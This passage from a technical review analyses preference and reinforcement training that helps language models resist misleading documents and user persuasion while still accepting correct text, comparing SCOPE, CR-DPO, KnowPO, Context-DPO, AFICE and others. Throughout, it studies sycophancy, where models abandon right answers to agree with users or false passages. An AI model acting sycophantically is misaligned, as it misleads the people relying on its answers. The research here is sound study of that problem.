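Research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user, has found similar damage. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. LLaMA2, one of the same models, accepted 75.2% when the researchers only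 prompted it to reason step by step, but it then resisted wrong suggestions poorly.

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of SCOPE to see what each contributed, but only on Qwen3-4B. The figures are percentages.

| Training pairs | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Without correct-context pairs | 93.1 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 15.7 |
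| Without irrelevant-context pairs | 93.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 93.2 | 16.6 |
| Without no-context pairs | 93.4 | 79.1 | 97.1 | 93.1 | 17.0 |
| Unmatched or random pairs | 92.4 | 72.7 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 23.6 |
| Misleading pairs only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |

Matching the pairs made the clearest difference. With unmatched or random pairs, accuracy on misleading text fell by 8 points and the correct-to-wrong rate rose to 23.6%. A likely reason is that a matched rejected response contains the very mistake that the misleading text encourages, rather than some other error, so training makes that mistake less likely.

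The evidence for including all four versions is weaker for this model. If the correct-context pairs specifically taught it to use true text, removing them should mainly have hurt accuracy with correct context. That accuracy fell by 1.5 points, but accuracy with no context fell by 1.9. Removing either of the other two kinds of control pair also lowered accuracy by one or two points almost everywhere. The control pairs may just help the model keep answering well in general, or some of these differences may be chance. Removing the correct-context pairs from Llama-3.2-3B's training would have been more informative, because misleading-only training damaged that model.

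### Whether balance prevents blanket distrust

Sun and colleagues argue that the correct-context and irrelevant-context pairs penalise a model that distrusts all context. These pairs discourage a model from contradicting every text, but not from ignoring the text. In 94% of the Qwen3-4B questions, the chosen response is one the model wrote with no context, and the model could fit the pair in all four versions by repeating that response whatever the text contains.

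These chosen responses are examples of ignoring the text, because the model never saw the document when it wrote them. Even the correct-context pairs therefore don't show how to use a true document. The filter on note-assisted responses adds to the problem by discarding any that contain phrases such as "answer key". It would probably discard a response that openly considered a misleading answer key and explained why it was wrong.

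In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built similar pairs to teach models to ignore a cue. The chosen response was the model's answer to a plain question, and the rejected one was its answer when the user expressed a preference for a wrong option. DPO on these pairs worked very well on Gemma 2 2B but was the least effective of their methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their tests used only wrong suggestions and plain questions, so a model that had also learned to ignore correct suggestions would not have scored lower.

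MIST can detect such a model, because the model would be equally accurate with correct context and with no context. But correct context raised the accuracy of the SCOPE-trained models, from 95.0% to 98.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.0% to 80.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. The next table gives this gain for each method, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +3.6 | +9.0 |
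| Warning in the prompt | +3.7 | +8.2 |
| SFT | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| Misleading-only DPO | +3.7 | −14.5 |
| Self-distillation | +2.7 | +10.7 |
| SCOPE | +3.1 | +8.0 |

The gains rule out complete distrust of all context, but they do not show that SCOPE taught either model to use true text, because both models gained slightly more from true text before training. On Llama-3.2-3B, correct context fixed at least 90 of the 305 questions (about 30%) that the untrained model got wrong unaided, and at least 80 of 280 (about 29%) after SCOPE. The model therefore kept an ability it already had.

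The gains also do not show that balance was necessary on Qwen3-4B, since misleading-only DPO preserved them just as well. Sun and colleagues interpret the drop in correct-context accuracy with the warning as a sign of blanket distrust, but the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy about as much on questions with no context, and the model's gain from correct text was unchanged. The evidence for balance comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where SCOPE avoided the collapse that misleading-only DPO caused.

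One way to train a model not to ignore a text is to ask it to judge the text. In the preference data for *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In half the pairs, the answer is wrong and the chosen response corrects it. In the other half, the answer is right and the chosen response confirms it. The model must consider the user's claim to reply properly, but it could still judge every claim purely from memory, so these pairs do not teach it to learn something new from a text.

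That requires training on questions that the model gets wrong unaided but right with a true document. In each pair, the chosen response uses the document and the rejected one repeats the model's own mistake. CR-DPO includes such pairs whenever the model's internal answer is wrong. SCOPE does not, even for the 887 Llama-3.2-3B questions that needed the private note, because the model wrote those chosen responses when given misleading text.

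In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of this kind on four small models and four question sets. One set taught a model to keep a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" Another taught it to correct a wrong answer after reading a note with true evidence. The researchers then measured how often pressure turned a right answer wrong and, separately, how often evidence turned a wrong answer right. MIST's average accuracies combine answers gained with answers lost, so they give only a lower limit on the rate at which wrong answers became right.

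Training against pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at updating on evidence in at least one of two tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking set, yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating on a reference note fell by 53.7. Training the same model on both kinds of pair reduced yielding on that set by 26.4 points and raised updating by 0.9.

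In 7 of the 16 combinations, joint training still improved the model on one measure and made it worse on another. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues trained, became 24.3 points worse at updating on the fact-checking set after joint training, compared with 18.1 points worse after training against pressure alone. Its joint data contained 986 updating pairs and only 233 pressure pairs, so a shortage of updating examples can't explain the drop. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive yielding to pressure and updating on evidence, which may make it hard to change one without the other. All the evidence in their experiment was true, so a model could do well by accepting every reference note and resisting every bare assertion, without checking whether either was right.

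## Training experiments that prefer answers, obedience to the text, or steadiness in argument

CR-DPO and SCOPE both label the response with the right answer as better. Other researchers have applied DPO to similar conflicts but choose the better response by different rules. Some prefer whatever answer a relevant document contains, even a false one. Others prefer a reply whose firmness matches the model's confidence, or one that leads a discussion towards the truth. Models trained under these rules treat false text in very different ways.

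### Using relevant text and ignoring the rest

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to take the answer from retrieved documents whenever the documents contain one, even if the documents are wrong, and to rely on their own knowledge otherwise.

In one example, the question is who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model's internal answer is Joe Biden. If a document reports that Biden has dropped out and Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, the chosen response gives Harris. Of the two rejected responses, one gives Biden, which ignores the document, and the other gives Mark Kelly, whom the document mentions only as a possible running mate. If the documents instead describe the 1968 election, the chosen response gives Biden and the rejected one gives Hubert Humphrey, the nominee that year.

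The chosen response can therefore be wrong. The answer "Biden" is out of date, and in other examples the chosen response repeats a plausible false answer that GPT-4 invented for the relevant document.

The researchers built their data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some passages do not answer the question. Each prompt holds four documents, at most one of which contains an answer. They trained two models with SFT and then DPO. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the document's answer when there was one, and kept its internal answer when there was none.

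| Training | Baichuan2-7B, uses relevant text | Baichuan2-7B, ignores irrelevant text | Llama-2-13B, uses relevant text | Llama-2-13B, ignores irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| SFT only | 71.1 | 36.5 | 76.0 | 42.9 |
| DPO only | 69.4 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |
| SFT, then DPO, with unequal lengths | 54.5 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |

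Adding DPO to SFT helped Baichuan2 use relevant text but did little for Llama-2. Response length mattered more. In the first version of the data, chosen responses were usually longer than rejected ones, and the models learned to prefer long answers. Answers from the models' own knowledge tended to be longer than those from the documents, so the models used the documents less. Rewriting every response as a standard sentence of similar length fixed this and raised Baichuan2's use of relevant text by 26 points.

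Zhang and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of pairs that penalise ignoring a useful document and pairs that penalise using an irrelevant one, because the two kinds push the model in opposite directions. They also tried ratios from 1:5 to 5:1 on Baichuan2. With more pairs of the first kind, the model used relevant text more often but also took more answers from irrelevant text. With more of the second kind, the reverse happened. As the ratio moved further from 1:1, each gain on one measure came with a larger loss on the other. As with the threshold in the InternalConf rule, the best ratio probably depends on the mix of texts the model will be given.

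Before KnowPO training, the more probable Baichuan2's internal answer was, the less often the model replaced it with the document's. KnowPO also made this relationship much weaker. That helps when the document is right, but it removes some of the model's protection against a false document on the right subject.

The training carried over to 4,000 medical questions. Baichuan2's use of relevant text rose from 58.7% to 96.2%, and the share of internal answers it kept when the text was irrelevant rose from 10.7% to 24.1%. SFT alone accounted for nearly all of both gains. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the documents were easier than those in the training data.

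### Obeying a false passage

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained models only on altered passages and always marked the passage's answer as the preferred one. To build the question set, ConFiQA, the researchers took facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, a public database, had GPT-4 write passages containing them, and then swapped names in the passages.

One question is who the head of state is in the country where the English footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered passage, Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The chosen response uses these claims to reach the answer Komšić, while the rejected response uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

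The table shows how often four models gave the passage's answer and the true answer on ConFiQA's simplest questions, which involve a single altered fact. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Passage's answer, untrained | Passage's answer, SFT | Passage's answer, Context-DPO | True answer, untrained | True answer, Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 |
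| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 | 44.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 | 43.3 | 11.6 |

The habit of following the passage carried over to Natural Questions, where the four models gave an altered passage's answer 94% of the time on average, up from 55%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses had almost no effect on either dataset. In KnowPO, SFT produced most of the improvement, so the weak result here may be due more to how Bi and colleagues ran SFT than to imitation in general.

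The argument for this training is that people often supply a text because they want the answer it contains. A company's internal rules, a law that changed last month or the plot of a novel may contradict what a model learned in training, and a model that answers from its training instead of the text is not useful in these cases. Bi and colleagues think the problem is getting worse because newer models rely more on what they learned in training. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1% of the single-fact questions, compared with 32.6% for GPT-4.

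Huang and colleagues saw the opposite when false documents led GPT-4o to abandon most of its right answers. Differences between the two tests could explain this. ConFiQA asks about famous subjects, and its passages mix swapped names with accurate descriptions, so a strong model may easily notice the swaps. Huang and colleagues also told the model to use the document.

The main objection is that a model can't learn from these pairs to tell an update from an error. Each training prompt contains only a passage and a question, so it doesn't indicate whether the user wants the passage's answer or the truth. For the Richard Daley question with the false document, Context-DPO would train the model to answer Philadelphia, and CR-DPO would train it to answer Chicago. Training on both would give the model contradictory labels for much the same prompt. If the prompt stated the user's aim, the model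 could learn to answer Philadelphia when asked what the document says and Chicago when asked what is true.

Bi and colleagues report that Context-DPO does not make models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, scores changed by at most 2.2 points across four models and three scoring methods, and some improved. But TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so these results show only that the models kept what they knew. When the prompt contained a false passage, training lowered the share of true answers by 22 to 32 points (last two columns of the table).

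### Holding a position according to confidence

When a user argues against a model's answer, the model should keep the answer if it is right and give it up if it is wrong. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this with a method called AFICE, which uses preference pairs built from estimates of the model's confidence.

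1. Sample the first 60 tokens of 20 answers to a question. From the model's internal activity on these samples, a small network estimates their *semantic entropy*, or how much they differ in meaning.
2. Convert the entropy into confidence, and lower it if the answer the model gave is one of the less likely samples.
3. Write a user's reply that argues for a different answer. This is a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if the model was wrong.
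4. Write five responses to the user, ranging from holding firm to agreeing fully.
5. Use the confidence to decide which responses are chosen and which are rejected, and train with DPO.

The formula in step 2 is

confidence = ρ^0.3 × e^(−0.7 × entropy)

where ρ is at most 1 and falls as the given answer becomes less likely relative to the samples. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 and the second factor is 1. At an entropy of 1, that factor is about 0.5.

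For step 5, the researchers divide the questions into thirds by confidence. Each third has six possible pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

| Confidence | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest third | Hold firm, concede slightly, stay neutral | Lean towards the user, agree fully |
| Middle third | Concede slightly, stay neutral, lean towards the user | Hold firm, agree fully |
| Lowest third | Stay neutral, lean towards the user, agree fully | Hold firm, concede slightly |

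These labels do not depend on which side is right. If the model is confidently wrong and the user corrects it, the training still favours maintaining its position. AFICE can therefore be no better than its confidence estimate, and it does not teach the model to assess the user's argument.

A model could also fit most of the labels just by learning to avoid strong positions. If it always preferred the more moderate response, whatever its confidence, it would rank the chosen response higher in 12 of the 18 combinations, tie in four and be wrong in two.

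The tests partly rule this out, because they score the model's final answer after two rounds of argument. In half of the comparison the model starts out right and the user is wrong, and in the other half the user is right and the model starts out wrong. A model that always gives in, or never does, therefore scores 50%. Zhao and colleagues took their training questions from MMLU and tested on other question sets. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

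| Method | Mathematics | Logic | Common sense | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 60.8 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| DPO with the model's own true-or-false judgement | 60.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| AFICE | 65.2 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

The quality of the confidence estimate made a large difference. When the researchers instead measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true, the same training procedure raised the logic score by only 1.5 points. Semantic entropy without any DPO did better than this version on every set. AFICE's training added 2 to 7 points to the scores from semantic entropy alone.

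### Balancing resistance and acceptance

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used known answers instead of confidence estimates to decide which responses were better. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss TriviaQA questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative responses, prompted either to persuade the other model in different ways or to be stubborn or agreeable. The alternatives form a tree of possible conversations. The score of a response is

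score = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the responses that directly follow it

Of two alternative responses at the same point, the researchers chose the one with the higher score. A response that says only "I disagree" gets no points for its own answer, but it scores 2 if it leads to two right answers later. The researchers then balanced the pairs that reward resisting a wrong answer against those that reward accepting a right one. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, first using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO.

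The next table shows, as average percentages, how often the models kept a right answer despite persuasion toward a wrong one and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the right one.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, keeps right answer | Llama-3.1-8B, accepts correction | Llama-3.1-70B, keeps right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
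| Accepting only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist made both models reject most corrections, much as training on misleading text alone damaged Llama-3.2-3B in the SCOPE experiments. It did not even help the 70-billion-parameter model keep its right answers, partly because some training runs left the model refusing to answer questions. Balanced training improved both Llama models on both measures. Mistral-7B gained less. It kept its right answers 53.0% of the time, up from 25.3%, but accepted corrections 59.2% of the time, down from 65.6%.

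If resistance to misinformation had been the only measure, training only to resist would have wrongly looked like the better method. On FARM, a test in which an adversary argues for misinformation, the 70-billion-parameter model adopted the false claim 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after training only to resist.

The researchers also examined what makes the balanced 8-billion-parameter model change its answer. It switches when it assigns a higher probability to the alternative than to its own answer, and they could predict its switches from these two probabilities with 96% accuracy. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference, and neither did the correctness of the alternative once the probabilities were known.

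This rule is better than InternalConf's, which uses only the model's own answer, and it explains why confident wording did not sway the model. But it still relies on the model's memory. If a user gives a true answer that the model rates as implausible, such as the name of an official appointed after its training, the model will tend to reject it no matter how good the evidence is.

The benefits extended to common-sense questions from StrategyQA, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model discuss with the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. Without the training, the pair's final accuracy was 78.5% when the smaller model spoke first and 73.2% when the larger one did. With balanced training for the larger model, accuracy hardly depended on the order, at 77.7% and 78.5% respectively.

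### Rewards instead of fixed pairs

In reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for good ones. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

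The training reward can favour truth or obedience to the text. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards obedience, and creates conflicts between text and truth by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, also reward faithfulness to the text, using automatically generated questions whose answers a program can check. They report that their models, trained without hand-labelled preferences, were more faithful than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 across 11 tasks.

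Rewarding true answers is less effective when a model nearly always follows the text. If every answer in a group repeats the false document, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, avoids this problem by also sampling answers without the document and adding them to the group as if the model had written them with the document present.

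Suppose four answers written with a false document are all wrong, and three of four written without it are right. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.3, so training makes it more likely when the false document is in the prompt. SCOPE's pairs similarly use responses written without context.

Knowledgeable-R1 also reduces the penalty for wrong answers written without the document, and adjusts the size of this reduction automatically during training. On one part of ConFiQA, the penalty fell to 1% of its normal size within eight steps, so the model was barely penalized for wrong answers of its own.

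The researchers reversed ConFiQA's scoring, so that the true answer counted as right when the passage was false. On multi-step questions with one false claim in the passage, Knowledgeable-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.5% to 43.9%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary GRPO. With true passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 75.1% and GRPO 77.6%. Some of the improvement came from better recall, since the model's accuracy without any passage also rose, from 25.9% to 36.7%.

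To check whether the model was just learning how often passages are false, the researchers varied that share in the training data.

| False passages in training | GRPO, true passages | GRPO, false passages | Knowledgeable-R1, true passages | Knowledgeable-R1, false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6 | 14.3 | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| 25% | 74.9 | 20.0 | 73.8 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 77.6 | 26.9 | 75.1 | 43.9 |

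The first row does not prove, as they claim, that the model learned to distinguish reliable from unreliable text, because with 1% false passages it did only 4 points better on them than the untrained model. The other rows are better evidence. If the model had only become more suspicious as the share of false passages grew, its accuracy with true passages should have fallen, but it rose by 3 points. The model must have become better at telling true passages from false ones or at recalling the answers. Swapped names may also make ConFiQA's false passages easier to recognise than ordinary errors.

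### Separate teachers for separate kinds of text

In *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that one set of training signals cannot easily teach a model both to follow good text and to reject bad text. Their method, RAPS-DA, starts by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on mostly reliable text, one on mixed or irrelevant text, and one on false text.

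Models trained on one kind of text did well on that kind and often badly on the others. The model trained on reliable text scored 60.5% with reliable text but only 11.0% with false text, about the same as the untrained model. The model trained on false text scored 47.2% with false text but 35.8% with reliable text, below the untrained model's 42.6%.

A fourth copy, the student, then learns from all three by *distillation*. It writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards those of the specialist for that kind of text. The method focuses on words where the student is confident but disagrees with the specialist, and gradually drops the easier words. After training, the student doesn't need a label for the kind of text.

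The table compares the methods' scores on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The last column shows results on questions from ConflictQA, which none of the methods used for training. Some of these questions come with true passages and others with false ones.

| Method | Reliable text | Mixed or irrelevant text | False text | ConflictQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 60.9 | 10.9 | 34.3 |
| SFT on all kinds | 49.7 | 67.5 | 22.6 | 39.7 |
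| GRPO | 51.4 | 70.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 52.1 | 72.0 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| RAPS-DA | 59.5 | 78.6 | 48.1 | 42.7 |

The student roughly matched each specialist on that specialist's own kind of text, but separate teachers alone were not enough for this. Without the selection of words, the student scored 26.1% with false text, 22 points lower than with it.

RAPS-DA beat plain SFT by 25 points with false text in the main tests but by only 3 points on ConflictQA. Knowledgeable-R1, which had also clearly beaten SFT with false text, did worse than SFT on ConflictQA. Much of what the models learned may therefore be specific to the texts they trained on. Wang and colleagues also tested the student on TruthfulQA without passages to check that it had kept its knowledge. It scored 4.4%, the same as the untrained model, but answers had to match the reference exactly, and with scores this low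 the test could easily miss a loss of knowledge.

These comparisons did not test Knowledgeable-R1 or RAPS-DA against a DPO-trained model, so they do not show that rewards or distillation work better than preference pairs. The nearest comparison is on MIST, where SCOPE beat a simpler form of self-distillation with both models. ConFiQA would suit a direct test because it has true and false passages for the same kinds of question. Researchers could train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same data, using the true answer as the chosen one for DPO.

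## Transfer tests: new kinds of misleading text, new questions and true text

As RAPS-DA's small lead on ConflictQA showed, a method's results on familiar data can be a poor predictor of its results on other data. New kinds of false text may still mislead a trained model. The model may also reject true text, either because training has made it reject text too readily or because its own knowledge is out of date.

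### Six styles of false text

Huang and colleagues tested whether CR-DPO's resistance depends on how a false text is written. For the 176 test questions in RedditQA, they supplied false text in six styles:

- a Reddit post written by a person, as in the main test
- a single sentence containing the wrong answer
- a true passage that a language model altered so that it led to the wrong answer
- an encyclopedia-style article with invented citations
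- a personal anecdote that mentions the wrong answer
- ten sentences that repeat the wrong answer in different words

For the question about refugees in Australia, for example, the single sentence might just state that the country resettles 80,000 a year, while the article might cite a made-up source for the same figure.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's false-context accuracy in each style, in per cent.

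| Style | Plain prompt | Untrained ExplicitSCR | CR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post | 9.7 | 43.8 | 71.6 |
| Single sentence | 9.7 | 49.4 | 76.7 |
| Altered passage | 11.4 | 41.5 | 72.2 |
| Article with citations | 3.4 | 34.7 | 72.2 |
| Anecdote | 16.5 | 46.0 | 76.1 |
| Repetition | 6.3 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.5 | 43.6 | 73.6 |

Without a document, Llama-3-8B answered 76.7% of these questions correctly. After CR-DPO training, its accuracy with false text was at most 5 points (nine questions) lower than that. Before training, articles with invented citations misled the model most, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. After training, they misled it no more than Reddit posts did.

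Two of the six styles were already familiar to the model, because its training data included false Reddit posts and passages that GPT-4o had altered for other question sets. The other four styles are better tests of transfer. The model averaged 74.5% on them, slightly better than its 71.9% on the two familiar styles.

The main limitation is that the researchers did not test true text in the same styles. A model that ignored every document would score about 77% in every row, so the high and steady scores don't prove good judgement, although Huang and colleagues take them as a sign that the model checks facts. CR-DPO did not ignore everything, since it scored 87.5% on RedditQA with true documents. But those documents were passages from websites and explanations by annotators, so the model may have learned to accept text of that kind while rejecting posts, anecdotes and bare assertions. Testing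 it with true anecdotes and true single sentences would help to show whether it judges content or style. It should score close to 87% if it judges the content and about 77% if it rejects the style.

All six styles were also tested on questions from RedditQA, one of the training sets, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would handle an anecdote or a repeated claim on an unfamiliar subject.

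### Leaving question sets out of training

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of CR-DPO on fewer question sets, using one pair of arguments per question. The table gives their situated faithfulness scores as percentages.

| Training questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | RedditQA | FreshQA | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
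| TriviaQA only | 68.5 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 69.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| All except RedditQA | 72.2 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 75.3 | 50.9 | 47.9 |
| All four training sets | 68.4 | 65.4 | 54.9 | 76.7 | 53.4 | 50.4 |

The model scored 65.1% on RedditQA with no training, 76.7% when its training data included RedditQA, and 75.3% when RedditQA was left out. It therefore kept almost nine tenths of the improvement without training on RedditQA. This is encouraging because RedditQA differs from the other training sets in having human mistakes and multiple-choice questions.

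But a model that ignored every document would also score 76.7% on RedditQA, and the untrained InternalConf rule scored 77.3%. Huang and colleagues do not give separate results for true and false documents in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from better judgement of posts or from a general shift towards the model's own answers, which works well on this set.

Training on TriviaQA alone transferred less well. It preserved most of the gain on PopQA but only about a third of the gain on RedditQA, and it left the model slightly worse on Natural Questions than before training. This may be partly because Llama-3-8B can answer about 70% of TriviaQA questions unaided, but only 43% of those in Natural Questions. If that 70% share also holds for the training questions, about 70% of the TriviaQA pairs reward keeping the internal answer, so the model may learn to rely too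 much on its memory for harder questions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on a wider variety of tasks generally helps. But the versions trained on more sets also had more questions (about 5,000 for one set, 12,900 for three and 17,900 for four), so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training a version on 5,000 questions drawn from all four sets would show how much variety contributes.

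Adding RedditQA also lowered scores on the other three training sets by 1.0 to 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that a small model has limited capacity to learn unfamiliar data. Mislabelled examples are another possible cause, since nobody checked the RedditQA training questions by hand. Adding RedditQA raised scores on FreshQA and ClashEval by 2.5 points each, but each set has 300 test questions, so changes of that size may be due to chance.

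### Two unfamiliar question sets

FreshQA and ClashEval are the strictest tests of transfer in the CR-DPO experiments because no version of the model trained on either. The full method, with two pairs per question, scored 5.9 points higher on average than the untrained model given the same written-reasoning prompt. The gain is smaller when compared with simply telling the untrained model to use the document, which worked better than the reasoning prompt on both sets.

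The next table compares CR-DPO with several alternatives. All figures are percentages.

| Method | FreshQA, true | FreshQA, false | FreshQA, score | ClashEval, true | ClashEval, false | ClashEval, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 91.3 | 2.7 | 47.0 | 88.0 | 10.7 | 49.4 |
| ImplicitSCR | 89.3 | 11.0 | 50.2 | 79.0 | 15.7 | 47.4 |
| Untrained ExplicitSCR | 66.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 79.0 | 11.3 | 45.2 |
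| Fine-tuned true-or-false labels | 92.0 | 12.7 | 52.3 | 87.3 | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| CR-DPO | 70.0 | 29.3 | 49.7 | 86.3 | 13.3 | 49.8 |

CR-DPO beat the plain prompt by 2.7 points on FreshQA and 0.4 on ClashEval. The standard error of each score is roughly 2 points, so either lead could be due to chance. On FreshQA, the ImplicitSCR prompt did about as well as CR-DPO without any training.

The fourth row shows the model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to label its own answers true or false. Its score collapsed on RedditQA, but on both of these sets it scored slightly higher than CR-DPO. It still judged its own answers poorly, labelling 62% of the correct ones on FreshQA and 88% on ClashEval as false, so it took most of its answers from the documents. A better method can gain little in this test, because following every document scores about 50% and even perfect choices would score only 66%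 on FreshQA and 60% on ClashEval. These limits are low because Llama-3-8B on its own answers only 32.7% of the FreshQA questions and 19.3% of the ClashEval questions correctly.

On ClashEval, training raised accuracy with true documents from 79.0% to 86.3% and barely changed accuracy with false ones. The model mostly learned to accept documents on subjects it knew little about, as it should. On FreshQA, it scored 29.3% with false documents and 32.7% without documents, so it resisted false documents about as well as its knowledge allowed. But with true documents, it scored 21 points below the plain prompt.

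Preference training did not cause that loss, because the untrained model already scored only 66.0% with true documents when it wrote out its reasoning. Asking the model to argue about its own answer seems to make it reject many correct documents about changing facts. CR-DPO, trained on other question sets, raised the score to 70.0%, which recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

### How common false text must be for the training to help

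Whether CR-DPO improves on the plain prompt depends on how often the documents are wrong. Let *p* be the share of documents that support a wrong answer. Switching to CR-DPO loses *L* points of accuracy on true documents and gains *G* points on false ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The table applies this formula to Llama-3-8B's results. The last column is the break-even point, the share of false documents above which CR-DPO does better.

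| Question set | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Loss on true text (points) | Gain on false text (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 2.3 | 61.9 | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 10.7 | 49.0 | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 9.0 | 28.4 | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 11.0 | 24.0 | 31% |
| ClashEval | 19.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 40% |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 21.3 | 26.6 | 44% |

On TriviaQA, for example, if 10% of documents were false, the plain prompt would get 87.6% of questions right and CR-DPO 82.9%. If 30% were false, the plain prompt would get 70.8% and CR-DPO 78.0%.

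Some of these estimates are rough. The loss on RedditQA is four questions, and if the true loss were 6 points, the break-even share would be 9%. On ClashEval, both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the 40% means only that the two methods perform almost equally there.

The break-even share is generally lower where the model knows more. A false document can only cause errors on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly, so training can prevent few errors when closed-book accuracy is low. This limits the method's usefulness, because people mostly add retrieval to supply facts the model lacks.

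The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on a false document were three times as bad as one on a true document, the gain would count three times as much, and the break-even share would fall to about 7% on TriviaQA and 21% on FreshQA. This weighting might suit questions where false text tends to be dangerous, such as those about drug doses.

A stronger model can achieve a much better trade-off without training. Averaged over the six sets, the ImplicitSCR prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 1.7 points on true documents and raised it by 36.1 points on false ones, so the break-even share of false documents is less than 5%. The corresponding average for CR-DPO on Llama-3-8B is about 23%.

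### How often retrieved text is wrong

Several studies give a rough idea of how often retrieved text is wrong, though there is no single error rate. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each of 1,000 questions from four sets, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers with and without the passages for 19.2% of the questions. The answer without the passages was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer with them was right in the other 52.6%.

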